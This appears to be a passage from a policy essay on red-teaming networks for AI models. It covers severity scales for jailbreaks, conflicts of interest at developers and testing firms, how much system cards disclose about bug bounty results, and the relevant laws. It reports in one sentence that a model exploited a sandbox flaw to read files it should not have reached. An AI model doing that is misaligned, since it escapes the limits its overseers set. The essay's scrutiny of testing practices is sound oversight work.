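Anonymity makes it harder for a developer to ask follow-up questions. FLARE-AI makes contact details optional but encourages people to provide them. A paid network can handle this better, because the intermediary already knows who its participants are and can pass on questions under a case number. But removing names may not keep participants anonymous. If a network has only one Hausa speaker, everyone who works with it will know who reported a fault in Hausa. The intermediary could rewrite the speaker's report in English and combine it with others before sending it to the developer.

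### Disputes over severity

Developers have a reason to underrate jailbreaks, since a serious one embarrasses them and may delay a launch, while participants have a reason to overrate them if a bonus depends on the rating. A published severity scale helps, but there has been no agreed scale for jailbreaks. The US government's restrictions on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 reportedly followed an alleged jailbreak, but Anthropic said nobody had shown it a concerning narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

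Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief. Quartz (2026) lists its four criteria: how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of task the gain covers, how easily someone could use the jailbreak in an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The scale measures capability against what is already available. SecurityBrief gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that identified the flaw before the public knew about it would have given attackers a major advantage, but one that identifies it now gives them none because ordinary scanners can do the same.

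This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it could be unfair to participants. If a developer takes six months to review a finding, other tools may have caught up by then, and the rating will fall because of the delay. The operator should base any credit or bonus on the finding's rating as of the day it arrived, and use a current rating to decide how urgently to act.

A single number can also hide why people disagree. FLARE-AI has separate questions about harm to individuals and harm to society, because researchers pointed out that flattery or subtle misinformation may seem minor in one conversation but become serious across millions.

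A participant who disagrees with a rating should be able to appeal to an expert who works for neither the operator nor the developer. At a 2024 DEF CON red-teaming event, an independent panel settled disputes over flaw reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a developer should overrule such an expert only if its leadership signs the decision, and that it should publish how often this happens. The expert could have ten working days to decide. Until the expert decides, the developer should apply temporary protections as if the higher rating were correct, because a few days of unnecessary filtering usually do less harm than leaving a dangerous jailbreak open.

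Some appeals will be about policy. If a participant thinks a model should never give advice on extreme fasting but the developer's rules allow it, a severity expert can estimate the danger but can't decide what the rules should be. The expert should send the case to the people who write the policy, and they owe the participant an answer too.

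## Reporting to the public when the operator has a stake

People can learn little about a model's overall safety from a public summary of one jailbreak, so they depend on the developer's account of its testing, usually a system card. The developer, the intermediary and the participants may all gain or lose depending on what it contains.

### Three conflicts of interest

A developer that runs its own network chooses what to test, who tests it, how long they have and which results to publish, and it also earns money from launching the model. Ahmad and colleagues explain that internal teams generally set the first priorities because they know most about the model and its earlier results, and that outside testers can then widen the list. This is sensible, but a developer could also leave out a subject because the results might be embarrassing, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether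 that was the reason.

The length of a test can affect what it finds. Suppose a team has a 20% chance of finding a particular jailbreak on each day of work. A three-day test would miss it 51% of the time, and a ten-day test 11% of the time. A developer that shortens testing to launch sooner is therefore also more likely to get a clean report.

Selective publication can mislead people even if every published sentence is true. Suppose a model has a serious fault and ten teams test it independently, each with a 30% chance of finding the fault. There is a 97% chance that at least one team will find it, but it is also almost certain that at least one will miss it. A developer that published only the clean results could therefore nearly always reassure the public, even though another team had probably found the fault.

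An intermediary has a different problem, because the developers whose models it tests are also its customers. Gray Swan is a useful example because it describes its business openly. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of the company's platform and counts more than 20 customers. Developers also pay for its contests. The October 2026 contest has four sponsors, and according to Gray Swan's *Latest News* page, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sponsored an earlier challenge with the UK AI Security Institute, raising the prize fund to $170,000.

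Gray Swan also sells Cygnal, which blocks dangerous behaviour while a model is running, and Shade, which attacks models automatically to find their faults. According to Link, Gray Swan trains the models behind both products on attacks from the Arena, which has generated more than a million of them. Gray Swan's sales page, *Stay Ahead of AI Threats*, offers customers tests against attacks that "haven't been publicly documented". Publishing those attacks would help other companies defend themselves, but it would make the service less valuable.

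A company with this structure benefits when developers are pleased with its reports, and also when other companies are worried enough to buy defences. These incentives don't necessarily cancel out, since the company can reassure one audience and warn another.

Gray Swan also has a personal connection to OpenAI, one of its customers. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a four-person panel that can halt the release of an unsafe model (Fortune, 2025). When OpenAI announced that he was joining its board, it disclosed that he was then Gray Swan's chief technical adviser. Readers also need to know how he handles the connection. The OpenAI Foundation set a good example when it appointed Paul Christiano, who also advises a US government body that evaluates AI models. It stated that in his government job he would recuse himself from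 all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. If OpenAI has a similar arrangement for Kolter and Gray Swan, it should publish it.

None of this is evidence that Gray Swan has softened a result or that Kolter has favoured the company. Using attacks to train defences also protects people. But readers can't examine the tests, so they need to know who would lose money if the results were bad.

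Participants have a smaller financial interest, apart from any outside business they have declared. But many hope to be invited again, which gives them a reason not to say publicly that the last campaign was too short. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's employees helps people get into its access programmes. This impression comes from informal discussions, so it doesn't prove favouritism, but people who share it may be careful about whom they criticise.

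### Do outside testers make the results independent?

Ahmad and colleagues make a reasonable argument that outside experts reduce conflicts of interest. Unlike an employee, an outside chemist has no OpenAI salary to protect and no bonus that depends on the launch. She may also have a professional reputation to lose if she endorses bad work. But the paper is OpenAI's account of its own practice, and it doesn't measure whether outside testers report more faults or speak more freely than employees do.

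Longpre and colleagues object that a company can choose outsiders who share its views. They cite research on the conflicts of interest that arise when companies select their own auditors, and quote a statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute and other civil society groups that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". They argue that programmes that give selected researchers access are an inadequate substitute for independent access.

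Both sides can be right because they mean different things by independence. An outsider can be off the company's payroll and still depend on it for access, instructions and the next invitation. Longpre and colleagues show why that dependence is a problem in principle, but they offer little evidence of how often it distorts results. They were also writing about released models, for which they suggest that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which researchers to authorise. Nobody can test a model before launch without the developer's cooperation, but the developer could let similar institutions choose some of the testers for a pre-launch campaign.

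A third criticism concerns the word "red-teaming" itself. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), Feffer and colleagues surveyed industry cases and research papers and found that red-teaming exercises differed in their purpose, the system tested, the people and resources involved, and what happened to the results. They concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre, or measures that make people feel safe without making them safer.

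Their criticism shows that a company tells the public very little when it announces that outside experts have red-teamed a model, because the announcement could describe an afternoon with three people or six months with a hundred. It doesn't show that any particular campaign was worthless, because they also accepted that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private.

### What a reader can learn from one system card

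Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, describes a bug bounty that Anthropic ran with Gray Swan to test Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Participants attacked Fable 5 itself in a private contest and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in a public one. Anthropic had fitted the older model with similar safeguards.

By 5 June, the public contest had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believed represented roughly 1,000 hours of effort. Participants found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak. None of the 2,000 submissions to the private contest succeeded. The table compares the passage with what a minimum public report should contain.

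| Item | What the passage gives | What a reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Fable 5 in private, Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards in public | Which snapshot of the safeguards each group attacked |
| Dates | Results up to 5 June 2026 | Start dates |
| Hours | About 1,000 in public, estimated from attempts | Hours in private |
| Testers | Private participants had to pass verification | How many people took part, and their experience |
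| Access | Anthropic's coding tool inside the Arena, with no API and no way to rewind after a block | Little more |
| Exclusions | Cybersecurity tasks only | Whether participants could propose other tasks |
| Pay and ties | Rewards for jailbreaks, with hourly pay as the private contest continued | The sums, and any other business between the two companies |
| Serious findings | Two narrow jailbreaks | Whether Anthropic fixed them |
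| Dissent | None | Whether anyone asked participants for their views |

A reader can reasonably infer that people working with the Arena's tools found these safeguards hard to break, but not that Fable 5 withstood 1,000 hours of attack. Dividing the hours by the attempts gives an average of 36 seconds per attempt. If each private submission took that long, the private contest amounted to only 20 hours. Submissions may have taken much longer, but a reader can't tell.

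The number of people matters because attempts are not independent. If 2,000 people each try once, they will probably try many different ideas, whereas ten people who each try 200 times may mostly reword the same few. A system card would list the same total number of attempts for both groups.

Anthropic deserves credit for listing several of the test's weaknesses: participants could not automate their attacks through an API, the private contest was short, and its entry requirements reduced the number of attempts. It also explained that the private contest would continue as hourly-paid work because it was so difficult, partly to keep participants engaged. Hourly pay should also produce better evidence about failed attacks.

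Other tests in the same card gave less favorable results, so a reader who saw only the bounty results would think the safeguards were much stronger. The UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single requests within a few hours. After about two more days, its attacks sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a cyberattack, though not reliably a complete one. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Trajectory Labs took five days to adapt an earlier attack to the launch safeguards, and then got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser.

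Details can get lost when a company turns technical results into an announcement. Anthropic wrote in the main text of its launch post that the bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in "over 1,000 hours of testing". It did not explain there that the hours were an estimate or that most of the counted attempts were against Opus 4.8. It mentioned the institute's progress in the next sentence, so the post was not one-sided. But many more people read a launch post than page 67 of a system card, so the post should state the figure's main limitation alongside it.

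The launch post also repeats praise from an outside partner that found Fable 5's safeguards more robust than those of any other model it had tested. The card describes this test but does not name the partner. Some testers have good reasons to stay anonymous, but without a name, readers can't check whether the partner has other business with the developer. The developer could at least state what kind of organisation the partner is and whether the two have any financial ties.

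Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 stated plainly that Anthropic had run most of the evaluations itself. This time, Gray Swan used Shade to test Fable 5.1 on tasks that Gray Swan had created independently. Shade failed to get useful information on 198 of 200 harmful or potentially harmful questions. Letting the tester write the tasks takes one important choice away from the developer, though the result also advertises a product the tester sells. The card also disclosed an embarrassing incident, even though Anthropic rated it as low severity. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have reached.

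### Who decides what counts as serious

A report of serious findings depends on a definition of "serious" that the developer may have written. In the later card, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the top level of its own draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, so readers cannot tell from the statement whether anyone had found one at the next level, "high".

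Anthropic adds up scores on the scale's four criteria to get a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. This helps prevent underrating. However, a technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted person is keeping it confidential, so the same jailbreak can get a lower rating while participants are under an NDA than after someone publishes it. Secrecy could therefore make a model look safer in a public report, so the developer should also publish the rating the technique would get if it became known.

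Anthropic has asked for criticism of the draft. A shared standard would be better than a separate one for each company, as long as people outside the industry help set the levels.

### How much developers usually report

The Fable 5 card is probably more informative than most. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 sources that appeared after release. It scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. A score of 0 meant no mention, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

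Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from the method. The researchers searched for third-party studies on each subject, so those studies were likely to cover it in detail, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every subject it left out. The researchers scored only how much an evaluation disclosed, not its quality.

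The study is indirect evidence about red-teaming. It left out cooperative evaluations by bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute because those cover other subjects, such as biological weapons. But its findings on motives apply more widely. It included ten interviews with people from organisations that develop models. One interviewee said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid reporting their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad.

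Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. Reports may not mention those of red-teamers much more often. In both of its 2026 cards, Anthropic states that it works only with data work platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its wellness standards, but the details are in its contracts with those platforms, and the cards don't include what workers earned.

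A good report on a campaign need not be long. An operator could write:

> Between 2 and 20 March 2027, 14 participants spent 310 hours attacking the release version of the model through its API. Five were new to the network, and three had previously worked for the developer. The developer chose the subjects to be tested and excluded voice. Participants earned $70 an hour, whatever they found. They reported six serious faults. The developer fixed four, reduced the risk from the fifth and accepted the risk from the sixth, for the reasons below. Two participants thought the launch should be delayed, and their statement follows.

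Disclosing how many hours of testing a model had would barely help attackers. Competitors might learn how much the developer spends on testing, but the public's interest in knowing whether a model had 20 hours of testing or 2,000 outweighs that concern.

### Remedies and their costs

**Publication rights** would let testers publish their own accounts after a security review. The contract could give the operator 30 days to object to specific passages that would reveal a working attack or an unreleased feature, after which the tester could publish everything else. The operator could not change the conclusions. It would have to pay people to review each draft, and some dangerous details might still get through. More seriously, testers who want to be invited back may never use these rights. Universities and nonprofits with other income are more likely to use them, so the rights would achieve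 most if some testers came from such organisations.

When the two sides disagree about a passage, an outside board could decide. It might have three members: a security expert, someone experienced in publishing sensitive research, and someone who represents users. If the board heard 20 disputes a year and each took half a day, paying each member $1,200 a day would cost $36,000 a year. The members would also need secure access to dangerous material, so three more people could leak it. An operator that appoints and pays the board could choose agreeable members, so members should have fixed terms, and the board should publish how often it overrules the operator. The board should also receive a list of all serious findings directly from the participants' reporting system, because even a very independent board can't object to the removal of findings it never sees.

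Funding is harder to separate from influence, even when it comes without conditions. Microsoft's gifts to 18 university laboratories have none. The University of Washington received $25,000 for Emily Tseng's laboratory (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*). At $50 an hour, that would pay for up to 500 hours of testing. Microsoft has not announced the other amounts, but if all 18 gifts were the same size, the total would be $450,000.

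A company that gives money without conditions still chooses who gets it and whether to give again. Pistorius also reports that Tseng previously held a fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she contributed to its AI safety work. The fellowship is no reason to doubt her research, and the university was right to mention it. Her case shows that people with the relevant expertise often have earlier ties to the companies they study, so readers need disclosure even when the money is unrestricted.

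A pooled fund would go further. Developers would pay into it according to a fixed formula, such as a share of revenue, and an independent body would select the testers and assign them to models. No developer could then punish a tester by withdrawing payment. But the fund would need staff, and developers would have to show unreleased models to people they hadn't chosen. If the fund were voluntary, a developer could also leave after a bad report. Contributors might share an interest in reassuring the public about the whole industry, so they shouldn't control the body that spends the money. Gray Swan's contests already have several sponsors, which makes Gray Swan less dependent on any one of them, but the sponsors still develop the kind of models under attack.

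**Testers' own statements** are a cheaper option. Anthropic printed the UK AI Security Institute's findings on Fable 5 in the institute's words, including a warning that the time its testers needed did not measure how robust the safeguards were compared with others. The developer's own summary might have omitted that warning. But the institute is a government body that doesn't need Anthropic's fees, and an individual participant may feel less free to speak. An operator could let participants write an unsigned joint statement and let a minority add its own, though in a small campaign the developer may still guess who wrote it. The absence of complaints is weak evidence unless the operator reports how many participants it invited to comment and how many replied.

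The most expensive remedy is to separate testing from sales. At a minimum, an intermediary could give its testing staff their own managers, pay them no bonus for selling defences, and keep salespeople from seeing a finding until the developer has had time to fix the fault. Outsiders would struggle to check whether this barrier worked. Splitting into two companies would be easier to see, but it could remove the income that supports testing and slow the flow of new attacks into defences. Gray Swan's products depend heavily on that flow. For a business of this kind, full disclosure and an internal barrier are a reasonable start. The case for a complete split is much stronger when the same company certifies that a model is safe and sells the product meant to make it safe.

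These remedies work better together. Publication rights are of little use to a tester who gets most of her income from one client, and a tester with secure funding still can't inform the public if her contract forbids it.

### What the law requires

Several laws now require large developers to publish safety information, but much less than the minimum report above would contain. Anthropic maintains a Frontier Compliance Framework for regimes such as California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. Under that framework, it engages outside evaluators, whose input informs its launch decisions. Some of what appears in a system card is therefore a result of regulation.

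California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to use third-party evaluators, so a developer could comply by disclosing that no outsider took part. A developer that did use outsiders would not have to publish their hours, pay or disagreements.

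SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe and justify each redaction, and they must keep the full text for five years. Regulators can use these records to check redactions later, but the developer alone makes the initial decision.

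Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident mostly covers actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights or a catastrophic risk that materializes. A jailbreak that a paid participant finds in a controlled test would not normally qualify, however dangerous.

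New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The act will require them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require them. An audit could establish whether a developer followed its own safety framework and kept accurate records of its tests. But the auditor would not necessarily repeat the tests, so a developer could pass by carefully following a weak framework.

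The European Union has the strongest expectation of outside testing. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies may sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must send a first incident report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They also agree to use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. A developer could exploit the second exception by offering poor terms and then reporting that no suitable evaluator would accept them.

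These rules apply to developers. They do not require an intermediary that only tests other companies' models to publish a safety framework, report incidents or undergo an audit, although a developer may pass some duties on by contract. If a developer misdescribes an intermediary's results, the intermediary has no duty under these laws to correct the record, and its NDA may forbid it to. Before the work begins, the intermediary can insist on the right to approve any description of its tests and to publish a correction. It should also decide in advance whether to audit developers under the Illinois law, because a company that sells a developer both tests and defences would struggle to show that it is independent enough to audit that developer.
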